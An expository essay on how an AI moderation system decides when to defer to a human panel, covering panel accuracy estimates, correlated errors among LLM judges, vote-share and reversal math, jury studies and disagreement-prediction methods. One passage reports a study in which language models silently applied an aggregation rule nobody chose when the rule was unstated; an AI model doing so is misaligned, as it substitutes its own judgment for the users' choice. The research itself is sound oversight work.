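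Only one worker assesses each call, so nobody can directly count how often workers agree. The researchers train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then measure how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model makes a confident prediction based on many workers' decisions, they infer that the workers would agree. Labels that combine this inferred agreement with the recorded outcome significantly improved precision on cases that workers treated as high-risk and the recorded outcome missed.

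Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, went further and trained a system, LECOMH, without any true labels. It starts from images that several experts have labelled, with some mistakes. An algorithm combines the experts' labels with a model's predictions into one consensus label per image, discards images where its confidence in that label is 0.5 or less, and treats the remaining labels as the truth. LECOMH then learns how many experts to consult on a new image and how to combine their answers with its own. This is *learning to complement*, in which human and machine decide together, rather than deferral. Because the model helps to make the consensus label, some of its mistakes can become part of the standard.

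More recent work still needs some true labels. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, train on consensus labels and sort annotators into groups that make similar mistakes. But to match a new user to a group, they ask the user to label a small set of images whose true labels are known, and they also test the system on true labels. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, do not train a deferral model. Their system lists the plausible answers and, if there are several, passes the case to the expert who is best at telling them apart. It finds that expert by comparing each expert's past answers with true labels. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of true annotations to as few as two per class, or 20 in all for a standard image set.

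### Using the estimate to decide who decides

Suppose the panel's accuracy is estimated at q = 0.87, the same as that of Spencer's juries, and c = 0.05. Under the standard rule, the AI should defer unless its best answer has at least an 82% chance (0.87 − 0.05) of being correct. If that chance is 80%, deferring has an expected loss of 0.18 and deciding has an expected loss of 0.20. But if shared errors have inflated the estimate and q is really 0.82, deferring has an expected loss of 0.23. Over 1,000 such posts, trusting the estimate adds an expected loss equal to 30 wrong decisions.

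A single average for all posts is also of limited use, since deferral with a constant q is just Chow's rule. The agreement rate can be calculated separately for different kinds of case. Spencer cites a count by Gastwirth and Sinclair from some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 trials where the judge called the evidence clear, and in 307 of the 516 where the judge called it close. The formula turns these into accuracies of about 95% and 72%. With c = 0.05, an AI that is 80% sure of its answer should hand over a clear case and decide a close one itself, the reverse of what most people would expect. In practice an AI would usually be less sure about close cases, and it would need a way to recognise them before anyone had heard the evidence.

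The AI's own chance of being right needs an estimate as well, because the AI has only verdicts to learn from. Suppose that the panel errs on a random 13% of posts, whichever answer is correct. A post that certainly deserves removal then has an 87% chance of being removed, and a forecast f of removal means that removal is correct with probability

(f − 0.13) / 0.74.

A forecast of 80% corresponds to a 90.5% chance that removal is correct, so the AI should remove the post alone. That chance reaches the 82% line at a forecast of about 74%. Under the verdict loss with the same c, the AI would need a forecast of 95%, but no accurate forecast could exceed 87%, so it would send every post to the panel. Whether the platform treats the panel's verdict as evidence or as the standard matters far more here than whether q is 0.87 or 0.82.

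Overestimating q also distorts this conversion. If q is really 0.82, the AI should decide alone when the forecast is about 67% or higher, so a platform that assumes q is 0.87 calls too many sittings.

### Errors that everyone shares

Panels of large language models, which many researchers now use to grade other models' answers, show how large shared errors can be, because on test questions the researchers know the correct answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would produce fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A common formula for the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

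k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation),

which here gives 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5.

These are AI systems that developers often train in similar ways, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for a judge and a jury. An agreement rate of 0.77 would imply that juries are right 82% of the time if that figure were 0.21, and 75% of the time if it were 0.39. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same bias directly. Judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

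An error that everyone makes can't be detected from the votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes that one common measure of a panel's uncertainty, which depends only on how the votes split, is zero for a unanimous panel whether it is right or wrong. If a minority uses a slur affectionately and nearly all other users read it as abuse, one panel after another removes the affectionate posts, moderators recruited from the same users agree, and the estimate of q goes up. Training on consistent decisions makes this worse, because it treats these posts as ones where the experts deserve trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. They suggest checking whether the decisions fall unevenly on different demographic groups, but say that the result isn't conclusive.

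Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. The examples have to come from a source whose mistakes have different causes from the panel's, such as DNA evidence in a trial. For the slur, the platform could ask the people who use the word. Such examples are rarely typical, though, and a panel may be much more accurate on posts that somebody can check than on posts that nobody can.

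### When there is no error to estimate

All of these methods require a correct answer that the panel could miss. If a jury's verdict settled what counts as guilt, the jury would be right in every trial and the judge in 77% of them, but the formula would still give an estimate of 87% for both.

The two sets of committees that judged the same NeurIPS papers in 2021 also agreed 77% of the time, so the formula gives 87% for them too. If a committee's decision is what makes a paper acceptable, the 87% is at most an estimate of how often a committee makes the decision that most committees would make on a paper, assuming that rate is the same for every paper. It can't be the committee's accuracy. The formula likewise gives 50% for a fair coin, which is how often the coin lands on each side.

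If the correct answer is the verdict the panel would reach under better conditions, the panel can still be wrong, but the second rater must also be estimating that verdict.

Most real panels decide both kinds of post, and mixing them lowers the estimate. Suppose that half of a platform's posts have a correct answer, which the panel and an equally good second rater each find 95% of the time. The other half are ironic insults on which either verdict is acceptable, and the two agree on half of those. Overall agreement is 70%, and the formula gives q = 0.82, although the panel is right on 95% of the posts that have a correct answer. The platform would then let the AI decide a threat case when the AI was 77% sure, although the correct threshold is 90%. To avoid this, the platform would have to separate the two kinds of post before measuring agreement. It can't use the agreement rate to separate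 them, because raters also disagree on hard questions that have a correct answer.

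## How disagreement among members relates to the verdict

Convening eleven people costs far more than asking a few users what they would do with a post. A platform that can't send every doubtful post to the panel might therefore measure how much users disagree and send the posts that divide them most. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, similarly want language models to flag, for human oversight, the cases on which the people who label data would disagree. Under the verdict loss, sending the panel the most divisive posts works only if those are also the posts on which it is most likely to reverse the AI.

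The *vote share*, p, is the fraction of users who favour one option, here removal, before any discussion. *Disagreement* is the chance that two randomly chosen users answer differently. It equals 2p(1 − p), by the same reasoning that gave 2π(1 − π) for two sittings, and is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if users split evenly. Ni and colleagues use p(1 − p), which ranks posts in the same order. They point out that shares of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same value although the majorities are opposite, so neither measure can be used to tell which side is larger.

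### From vote share to verdict

Suppose that the platform draws an odd number of members, n, at random for each sitting, that members vote as they would have answered beforehand, and that a simple majority decides. The chance that exactly k members favour removal is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Adding up the cases in which they form a majority gives the chance that the panel removes the post:

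π = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three members and p = 0.6, all three favour removal with probability 0.216 and exactly two do with probability 0.432, so π = 0.648.

Condorcet's theorem uses the same sum, with p as a voter's chance of being right. Here p is the share of people on one side, so the formula doesn't require a correct answer. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman state the condition that every voter has the same p. A random draw satisfies this condition even though users differ, because before the draw every seat has the same chance of going to someone who favours removal.

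An AI that knows p gives the answer that most users favour, and the panel reverses it whenever most of the members drawn happen to favour the other answer.

| Vote share | Disagreement | Reversal, 1 member | Reversal, 11 members | Reversal, 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.495 | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 30% | 8% | under 0.01% |
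| 0.90 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

Disagreement on a 60/40 post is 0.48 whatever the size of the panel, but a panel of 11 reverses the AI about 25% of the time and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. Disagreement also changes little near an even split. It is only 0.015 higher on the 55/45 post than on the 60/40 post, but a panel of 101 is over seven times as likely to reverse the AI on the 55/45 post.

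With a convening cost of 0.10, the AI should defer when the reversal probability is above 10%. For a panel of 11, this happens when the larger side has less than about 68% of users, which corresponds to a disagreement above 0.43. For a panel of 101, it happens when the larger side has less than about 56%, or a disagreement above 0.49. A platform that tuned its disagreement threshold on a small panel would therefore convene a large one far too often if it kept the same threshold.

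A panel must be much larger when opinion is closely split. It needs about 41 members to bring the reversal probability below 10% on a 60/40 post, and about 165 on a 55/45 post, because halving the distance from an even split takes four times as many people. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of the same form in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*. The size a random panel needs to match the population within a given margin grows with the inverse square of the margin and doesn't depend on population size.

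Real panels are not independent draws from the population. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), people decline invitations at different rates, so a panel drawn evenly from the volunteers would probably be older and more educated than the population. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which organisers invite a large random sample and use quotas to draw the panel from those who volunteer. Both steps change the verdict distribution. Suppose that 45% of all users would remove a post, but 55% of the users who volunteer would. A panel of 101 drawn from the volunteers removes it 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a panel drawn from all users, even though disagreement is 0.495 in both groups.

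Quotas can make the verdict more predictable. Suppose that 90% of women and 30% of men favour removing a post, so that p = 0.6 if there are equal numbers of each. If a panel of 101 must be split as evenly as possible between women and men, the chance of a majority for keeping the post falls from about 2% to about 0.5%, because the panel can no longer have too many men by chance.

### Distance from the threshold

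A simple majority puts the decision threshold at one half, which is also where disagreement is highest. Other rules put the threshold elsewhere. Suppose a panel of 101 removes a post only if two-thirds of its members agree, which takes 68 votes. At p = 0.5, disagreement is at its highest, but the chance of 68 votes is about 0.03%, so an AI that keeps the post is almost sure to match the verdict. At p = 2/3, disagreement is lower, at 0.44, but the verdict is much less predictable, with a 49% chance of removal.

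What matters is how far the vote share lies from the threshold t, compared with how much the share on a panel varies by chance:

distance = (p − t) × √n / √(p(1 − p)).

For a 60/40 post and a simple majority, this is 0.68 with 11 members and 2.05 with 101. For an evenly split post under the two-thirds rule, it is −3.35 with 101 members. A value above about 2 or below about −2 means the verdict is nearly certain. Disagreement enters the formula only through p(1 − p), which affects how much the panel's share varies. The level of disagreement gives no information about t or n.

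The threshold also changes which answer the AI should give. Suppose an 11-member panel votes on a 60/40 post, which stays up unless enough members vote to remove it. The panel removes the post 75% of the time under a simple majority rule, 30% of the time under a two-thirds rule (eight votes), and 0.4% of the time if removal has to be unanimous. The AI should remove the post under the first rule and keep it under the other two.

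In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld review work on how a group's accuracy depends on its members' competence, its decision procedure and its size. The predictability of a group's verdict also depends on the procedure and the size, so it can't be determined from disagreement among the members alone.

### When the AI doesn't know which side is larger

So far the AI has known p. Now suppose that a post uses slang which the AI can't interpret but nearly all users can. The AI is 85% sure that users split 95 to 5 in favour of removing it, and gives a 15% chance to a 95 to 5 split against. Disagreement is 0.095 either way. A panel of any size will almost certainly follow the 95%, so if the AI removes the post, there is a 15% chance that the panel would reverse it.

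Compare the slang post with a post on which the AI knows that members split 60/40, and which would go to a panel of 101. Disagreement is five times as high, at 0.48, but the reversal probability is only 2%. Suppose the platform has 1,000 posts of each kind and the panel can review only 1,000 in total. If the platform ranks posts by disagreement, it sends the 60/40 posts to the panel, and the AI makes about 150 decisions on the slang posts that the panel would have reversed. If it ranks them by reversal probability, it sends the slang posts, and the panel would have reversed about 21 of the AI's decisions on the 60/40 posts.

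The order also depends on the size of the panel. A panel of 11 would reverse the AI on 25% of the 60/40 posts, which is more than 15%, so choosing posts by disagreement would pick the right ones here.

A panel can therefore reverse a well-trained AI either because the vote is close enough for the draw of members to decide it or because the AI doesn't know which side is larger. Close votes account for the reversal probability that would remain if the AI knew the vote share, and the AI's ignorance of the share accounts for the rest. Both reasons apply to the third post in this table.

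| What the AI believes | Expected disagreement | Reversal by 11 members | Reversal by 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, and it knows which way | 0.48 | 24.7% from the close vote | 2.1% from the close vote |
| 95/5, and it is 85% sure which way | 0.095 | 15% from ignorance | 15% from ignorance |
| 60/40, and it is 85% sure which way | 0.48 | 24.7% from the close vote and 7.6% from ignorance | 2.1% from the close vote and 14.4% from ignorance |

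Enlarging the panel removes reversals of the first kind but not the second. When a large body decides by simple majority, nearly all reversals come from ignorance, and disagreement among members gives no information about that ignorance.

Ignorance is also easier to fix. On the slang post, the AI could ask three randomly chosen users and follow their majority, which would match the population's minority view less than 1% of the time. On the 60/40 post, asking three users would not help, because the AI already knows the split and the remaining doubt is about who will be on the panel.

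Estimates of disagreement can easily mix up the two kinds of doubt. For the slang post, the chance that a random user favours removal is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815. An engineer who put this average into the formula for disagreement would get 0.30, about three times the true figure. Even the inflated 0.30 is lower than 0.48, so it doesn't correct the ranking. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori and Matsui, 2020) cites earlier work that found bias in disagreement rates derived from a classifier's probabilities, and develops ways to check forecasts of disagreement against several labels per case.

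Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show how to tell whether a model is uncertain because cases are ambiguous or because it can't read clear ones. Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast, based on an X-ray. With one label per scan, both kinds of scan produce half yes and half no. With labels from two independent doctors per scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of yes and no equally often, while clear scans produce only pairs that agree.

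The platform could do the same with pairs of users. Among posts with an AI forecast of 81.5%, two users would disagree 30% of the time if every post had that vote share, and 9.5% if the posts were all lopsided one way or the other. For some common measures of uncertainty, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per case are enough to approximately separate ignorance from disagreement among labelers. The result is an average over all cases with the same forecast, so it shows how much of the AI's doubt comes from ignorance, but not which way a particular post goes.

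Using the vote share before a sitting to find the posts that could go either way takes much less work than holding several sittings on the same posts. But it works only to the extent that this vote share determines the verdict.

### When disagreement ranks cases correctly

Let g be the distance of p from one half. Then

disagreement = ½ − 2g²,

so disagreement falls as g grows. With a simple majority and a fixed number of members, the reversal probability also falls as g grows. Ranking posts by disagreement is therefore the same as ranking them by reversal probability if the AI knows the vote share of every post, the same size of body would decide them all, a simple majority decides, and members don't change their minds. Under these conditions, a platform with a fixed number of sittings can use disagreement directly, provided that all reversals are equally serious. A platform that sets a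 convening cost instead has to convert disagreement into a reversal probability first.

In practice, engineers have to predict vote shares, and the error in their predictions is enough to break the first condition. A platform can satisfy the second and third by design. The conclusion is different again if the platform has one standing panel whose members never change. If each member would always vote the same way on a post, a panel that would split six to five gives the same verdict at every sitting, just as a unanimous panel would.

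### Members who change their minds

The last condition is the least realistic, because the purpose of a sitting is to let people influence each other. The psychologist J. H. Davis proposed a way to model this in 1973. A *social decision scheme* is a table that gives, for each way the members could be divided at the start, the probability of each final decision. If D(k) is the chance that a panel with k initial supporters of removal ends up removing the post, the formula becomes

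π = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × D(k), for k from 0 to n.

The earlier formula is the special case in which D(k) is 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, stress that the scheme sums up everything that happens between the members' private opinions and the group's decision, such as persuasion, conformity, forgotten facts and the wish to get along, and not just the official voting rule. They print several schemes for groups of 11, which give very different results on the same 60/40 post.

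| Scheme | Chance that 11 members remove a 60/40 post | AI's best answer | Reversal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger faction wins | 75% | remove | 25% |
| Each faction's chance equals its share of the members | 60% | remove | 40% |
| Any option with at least one supporter has an equal chance | 50.2% | remove | 49.8% |
| Strong bias towards keeping | 13% | keep | 13% |
| One supporter of keeping is enough | 0.4% | keep | 0.4% |

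Kerr and colleagues say that the majority scheme has the widest empirical support, especially for questions of taste, politics or ethics, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer. They know of no study that found the second scheme to be accurate. The third may apply when members don't care much about their opinions. In a separate study, Kerr found that the larger faction's advantage shrank as the issue became less important. If that holds for the platform, a panel's verdicts on trivial posts would be harder to predict from the vote share than its verdicts on serious ones.

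The last scheme, called "truth wins", fits problems whose answer anyone can recognise on hearing it, such as simple mathematics problems. A panel might behave this way when a post looks like a threat and one member points out that it is a line from a song. Kerr and colleagues add that "correct" here means only that the group shares a standard by which the argument succeeds. In their example, Galileo's inquisitors were sure that everything revolved around the earth, and evidence of Jupiter's moons didn't persuade them.

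Disagreement can still rank posts correctly when members change their minds. The first three schemes treat removing and keeping alike, and a larger faction never does worse than a smaller one. Under any such scheme, the reversal probability falls as the vote share moves away from one half, so the ranking holds, although the probabilities may be much higher than under a plain vote. The condition that members don't change their minds is therefore stricter than necessary, because it is enough that discussion doesn't favour one of the two answers.

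When discussion does favour one answer, greater disagreement can go with a lower chance of reversal. Suppose the panel keeps a post whenever at least one of its 11 members favours keeping it. If users split evenly, the panel almost certainly includes such a member, and an AI that keeps the post faces a reversal probability of 0.05%. If 90% of users favour removal, disagreement is only 0.18, but there is a 31% chance that no supporter of keeping gets a seat, in which case the panel removes the post and reverses the AI.

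### First ballots and verdicts

Juries provide the best evidence on how often the initial majority wins. For *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors in two cities after their trials and reconstructed the first ballots. In roughly one case in ten, the minority persuaded the majority. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation matters little because the first ballot largely settles the outcome. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports that a later review by Devine and others, mostly of mock juries, also put the majority's success rate at about 90%.

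Hans and colleagues also analysed first ballots from the National Center for State Courts' survey of felony trials. Of 89 juries with a strong initial majority for conviction, 11 acquitted (12%). Of 71 with a strong initial majority for acquittal, 3 convicted (4%). An AI that had seen the first ballots and predicted the majority's verdict would have been wrong in 14 of these 160 trials, or nearly 9%. The formula that leaves out changes of mind would predict no such reversals.

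The studies conflict on whether these changes of mind favour one side, which matters for the ranking. Hans and colleagues cite a review of mock juries by MacCoun and Kerr, in which two-thirds majorities for conviction got their verdict 67% of the time and two-thirds majorities for acquittal got theirs 94% of the time. Disagreement among the jurors is the same in both cases, about 0.44. But real juries that began evenly split often convicted. Kalven and Zeisel counted 5 convictions in 10 such cases, and a later study by Sandys and Dillehay found convictions in 71% of 24 cases.

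Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, use the same survey as Hans and colleagues and report that substantial majorities prevailed 89% of the time when they favoured conviction and 87% when they favoured acquittal. They see no bias towards acquittal. The 87% figure doesn't match the earlier count, in which only 3 of 71 juries went from acquittal to conviction. Hung juries can't explain the difference, because Hans and colleagues found only two among all the strong majorities. The gap between 12% and 4% in the earlier count is also small enough to be chance. An engineer could reasonably start by assuming that discussion affects both sides equally, but would need the panel's own records to check.

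The first ballot also often comes after some discussion. In the survey, about two in ten jurors said their jury voted right at the start of deliberations, four in ten said early on, and four in ten said in the middle or later. By then some members had probably persuaded others. According to Waters and Hans, 62% of about 3,500 jurors changed their mind at least once during the case, and 24% did so during deliberations. So the 90% success rate probably overstates how well an AI could predict verdicts from opinions collected before deliberations, even if it knew the jurors' own opinions.

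Members can also still disagree privately after a verdict. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By their most cautious measure, 38% of juries included at least one juror who would have reached a different verdict.

When a body has to be unanimous, disagreement does predict whether it will reach a verdict at all. Waters and Hans found that 80% of juries with a closely split first ballot ended with a conviction or an acquittal, so about one in five hung. A hung sitting that has to start again makes deferring more burdensome, as a void one does, so here high disagreement is a reason to defer slightly less. *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, a study of 110 juries, found that larger juries hang more often than smaller ones, so a platform with a unanimous panel that adds members to make its verdicts more predictable will also get fewer verdicts.

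Discussion can also move a whole population's opinion. Brustle and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientist James Fishkin that a citizens' assembly should decide as the entire population would if it deliberated. Fishkin also devised the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of people answer the same questions before and after discussing an issue, to measure how far the vote share moves. Suppose that support for removing a kind of post rises from 40% to 60% in such a poll. Disagreement is 0.48 both times, but a panel of 101 whose opinions moved in the same way would remove the post 98% of the time instead of 2%. An AI trained on opinions from before the discussion would give the wrong answer almost every time, and the platform could not detect this from any measure of disagreement. The shift is easy to correct for if it is about the same for all posts of a kind, since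 the AI can forecast the share after discussion instead.

### How the votes are combined

With more than two options, the verdict depends on the rule for combining members' opinions as well as on the opinions themselves. Suppose that 40% of members want to keep a post, 35% want to attach a warning and 25% want to remove it. If the option with the most votes wins, the post stays up unchanged. If the top two options go to a second round and everyone who wanted removal prefers a warning to leaving the post unchanged, the warning wins with 60%. The chance that two randomly chosen members have different first choices is 0.655 under both rules.

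*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what language models do when the rule for combining users' preferences is left open. In each case, two users rated five options, and the model had to recommend one for both. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating. Another picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither user is too unhappy. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. The first rule favours C, by 10 to 8, and the second favours D, by 4 to 1.

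Du gave three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) 1,200 cases in which the two rules picked different options. Half had random ratings and half real film ratings. When the request didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option. Instead, they explained what each rule would lead to and asked which one the users wanted. When the users left the choice to the models, they always recommended an option.

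The rate was near zero under the second condition partly because the prompt told the models to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. The first condition is more relevant to deferral. A platform that asks an AI to decide as its users would, without stating a rule, should expect an answer based on a rule nobody chose.

The models also differed in which rule they used. When Du let them choose, 58% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on the film ratings matched the highest total, compared with 41% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 86% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. All three applied both rules without error when told which to use, so the differences don't come from poor arithmetic.

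Du's test involves two users who rate films separately, which is very different from a panel that discusses a post and votes, and it doesn't measure how well the models would forecast a verdict. But the same gap would arise if engineers gave an AI the members' opinions and left it to guess how the panel combines them. When Du repeated the same prompt on 250 cases, the recommended option changed in 8% to 20% of them, depending on the model. An AI that guesses the panel's rule anew each time would add reversals that neither a better estimate of the vote share nor a larger panel could remove.

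## How well disagreement can be predicted, and what it contains

Even when disagreement among users would rank posts correctly, a platform has to estimate it before anyone has rated the post. Researchers have built several systems that predict disagreement and send the most divisive cases to people, mostly for medicine and content moderation.

### Predicting disagreement directly

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, wanted to use AI to find the patients who would benefit most from a second doctor, based on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and a patient with grade 3 or higher needs a specialist. Each photograph typically had grades from one to three doctors, and on more than 20% of the photographs the doctors disagreed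 about whether to refer the patient.

The obvious method is to train a classifier to predict what share of doctors would give each grade, then calculate the disagreement from those shares. (Disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which equals 2p(1 − p) when there are two grades.) Raghu and colleagues proposed predicting disagreement directly. They calculated the disagreement on each training photograph from the doctors' grades, labelled it high or low, and trained a model to predict that label from the photograph.

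Their argument for the direct method starts from the fact that doctors see more than the model does, such as the patient's medical history. Let p be the vote share among people who see everything. Many cases with different values of p look the same to the model, and the classifier learns only their average. Putting that average into the formula gives

2 × average(p) × (1 − average(p)) = average of 2p(1 − p) + 2 × variance of p.

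The first term on the right is the expected disagreement, which the direct method predicts. The second is a bias, which disappears only if the model's input fixes p. For the slang post, which the AI is 85% sure users would vote 95 to 5 to remove, the variance of p is 0.103. The classifier's figure of 0.30 is therefore the sum of 0.095 expected disagreement and 0.207 bias.

In a toy version, each case is a number, with half drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1. People see the number and say which curve it came from, but the model is given only its distance from zero. At a distance of 3, people are almost unanimous, but the distance doesn't show which curve they chose. The classifier therefore gives 50/50 odds at every distance, and its disagreement score is always 0.50. The direct method can learn that disagreement falls from 0.50 at zero to about 0.005 at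 a distance of 3.

The direct method had an AUC of 78.1% on the eye photographs, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen photograph with high disagreement above one with low disagreement. A standard classifier reached 73.4%, and an improved one 76.6%.

For a platform with a panel, though, the bias is useful. It measures how unsure the AI is about which way people lean, and with a large panel this uncertainty causes nearly all reversals. Suppose the AI knows that users split 95 to 5 on a slang post but has no idea in which direction. The direct method puts disagreement at 0.095 and the classifier puts it at 0.50. On a post the AI knows is split 60/40, both give 0.48. A panel of 101 would reverse the AI on 50% of posts like the slang post and 2% of posts like the 60/40 one, so the classifier ranks the two posts better even though its forecast of disagreement is worse. If the AI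 is 85% sure of the direction on the slang post, the bias is too small to change the order, and both methods rank the 60/40 post higher.

### Whether a group of doctors overturns the majority

Raghu and colleagues also had a small set of photographs, each typically graded by more than ten specialists individually. Three doctors had also graded each photograph separately, then discussed it and agreed on a single grade. The researchers tested whether the models' disagreement scores, learned from individual grades, predicted when this consensus would differ from the majority of the individual grades. The best direct model had an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 79.0% for the best classifier. On the yes-or-no question of referral, the AUCs were 86.2% and 85.5%.

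Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring reversals, with the majority view of individual doctors in place of the AI and the three discussing doctors in place of the panel. It supports using disagreement as a stand-in for reversals, because discussion tended to overturn the majority on the same photographs that divided individuals. But an AI that gives its own answer can be wrong where the doctors all agree, and this test leaves out such cases. The doctors were also trying to establish a fact, and Raghu and colleagues treat the consensus as the best available estimate of it.

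Individual doctors tended to give lower grades than the group did. An AI that learned this could correct its answer and avoid some reversals without convening the group.

### Ratings on a scale

When people rate on a scale, there are several ways to measure how far apart they are. Raghu and colleagues used *variance* as well as disagreement, because doctors who give grades 1 and 5 differ more than doctors who give grades 1 and 2. These made-up photographs show how the measures relate to a decision at grade 3:

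| Doctors' grades | Disagreement | Variance | Doctors who would refer the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 1, half give 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Half give 2, half give 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Half give 1, half give 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 50% |
| A fifth give each grade | 0.80 | 2 | 60% |

Neither measure distinguishes the two photographs, although a vote on referral would be unanimous for the first and tied for the second. A platform that rates posts for severity and removes those above a cut-off should therefore predict what share of raters would put a post above it.

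Variance is highest when people form two opposed camps, but it can also be high when opinions are spread evenly. Pavlopoulos and Likas used a measure of how far the ratings depart from a single peak, which targets opposed camps more directly. They had a model predict disagreement as a separate class, which improved its predictions of the other classes.

Variance was harder to predict than disagreement on the eye photographs. The best direct model had an AUC of 74.8%, and the classifiers had 70.6%.

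### Comparing the AI's confidence with the crowd's

An AI can also hand over a case when its own confidence doesn't match how divided people are. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) combines a text classifier trained on majority labels with a second model that estimates how people's answers would split. The system abstains if the classifier's probabilities are too far from the estimated split. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure that a post is hate speech, but the second model estimates that 60% of people would call it that. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal, is then 0.35.

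The classifier and the crowd can also both split 55/45, which gives a distance of 0 even though there is no clear answer. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the classifier's uncertainty to the score, which usually helped in their experiments.

They found no hate speech data with more than five labels per post. To estimate how a crowd would label a post, they trained a separate small model for each of 24 people who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the models' predictions. For a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they had about 100 labels per item, so they could train directly on how the labels were divided.

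On hate speech, the method did about as well as abstaining whenever the classifier's confidence was low. The area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of posts answered was 0.929 for the method and 0.930 for the simple rule. On the sentence task, the method did better, with an area of 0.858 compared with 0.811, and at 90% accuracy it could answer 36% of items, compared with 8% for the simple rule. The sentence test had only 312 items, but the difference suggests that many labels per item are more useful than many items with a few labels each.

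The method also did better on three sets of hate speech data that it had not trained on. For each set, however, Khurana and colleagues report only the group of labellers that gave the best result, so these figures probably overstate the method's performance.

Under the verdict loss, this rule would waste sittings. If the classifier gives a 95% probability that a post should be removed and the crowd estimate puts support for removal at 5%, the distance is 0.90 and the system abstains. An AI that trusted its crowd estimate would keep the post without a sitting. A sitting makes sense only if the AI doubts the estimate or the estimated split is close.

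### Two reasons to call a moderator

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, gave one model two things to predict from a comment: whether most raters would call it toxic, and how much they would disagree. Their disagreement score is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

which is 0.8 for a 60/40 split and 0.1 for a 95/5 split. It equals twice the minority's share and ranks comments in the same order as 2p(1 − p). They used about 388,000 news-site comments that at least ten people had rated.

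They used *conformal prediction* to decide which comments a moderator should see. This method uses labelled cases outside the training data to widen each prediction into a set or range that contains the right answer for a chosen share of cases, here 90%. A comment goes to a moderator if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the range for disagreement extends above a threshold the moderators choose.

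Learning to predict disagreement slightly improved the model's toxicity predictions. F1, which combines the share of flagged items that deserve the flag with the share of deserving items that get one, rose from 71.6 to 72.5 at best. The best model's disagreement scores were off by 0.166 on average, a large error when most comments score between 0.4 and 0.8. If its errors followed a bell curve, a 90% range would extend about 0.35 either way. The actual score of a comment with a predicted score of 0.5, a 75/25 split, could then be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, so a rule that sends a comment to a moderator when its range reaches 0.8 would send this one. In the simplest version of the method, the range is equally wide for every comment, so using it is the same as lowering the threshold on the predicted score by a fixed amount.

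When the model was uncertain between "toxic" and "not toxic", its best guess contradicted the majority label in about 41% of cases. The model's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.28 with disagreement among raters, which is some evidence that a platform needs to track the two separately.

### Language models as forecasters of disagreement

Large language models might predict disagreement without thousands of labelled examples, because their training text contains so many people's opinions. Ni and colleagues gave models the same guidelines as the human labellers and had them estimate the share of labellers who would answer yes. They tested 60 set-ups on five datasets about hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Some set-ups used ordinary chat models, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Others used *reasoning models*, which developers train on problems with checkable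 answers, such as mathematics and code.

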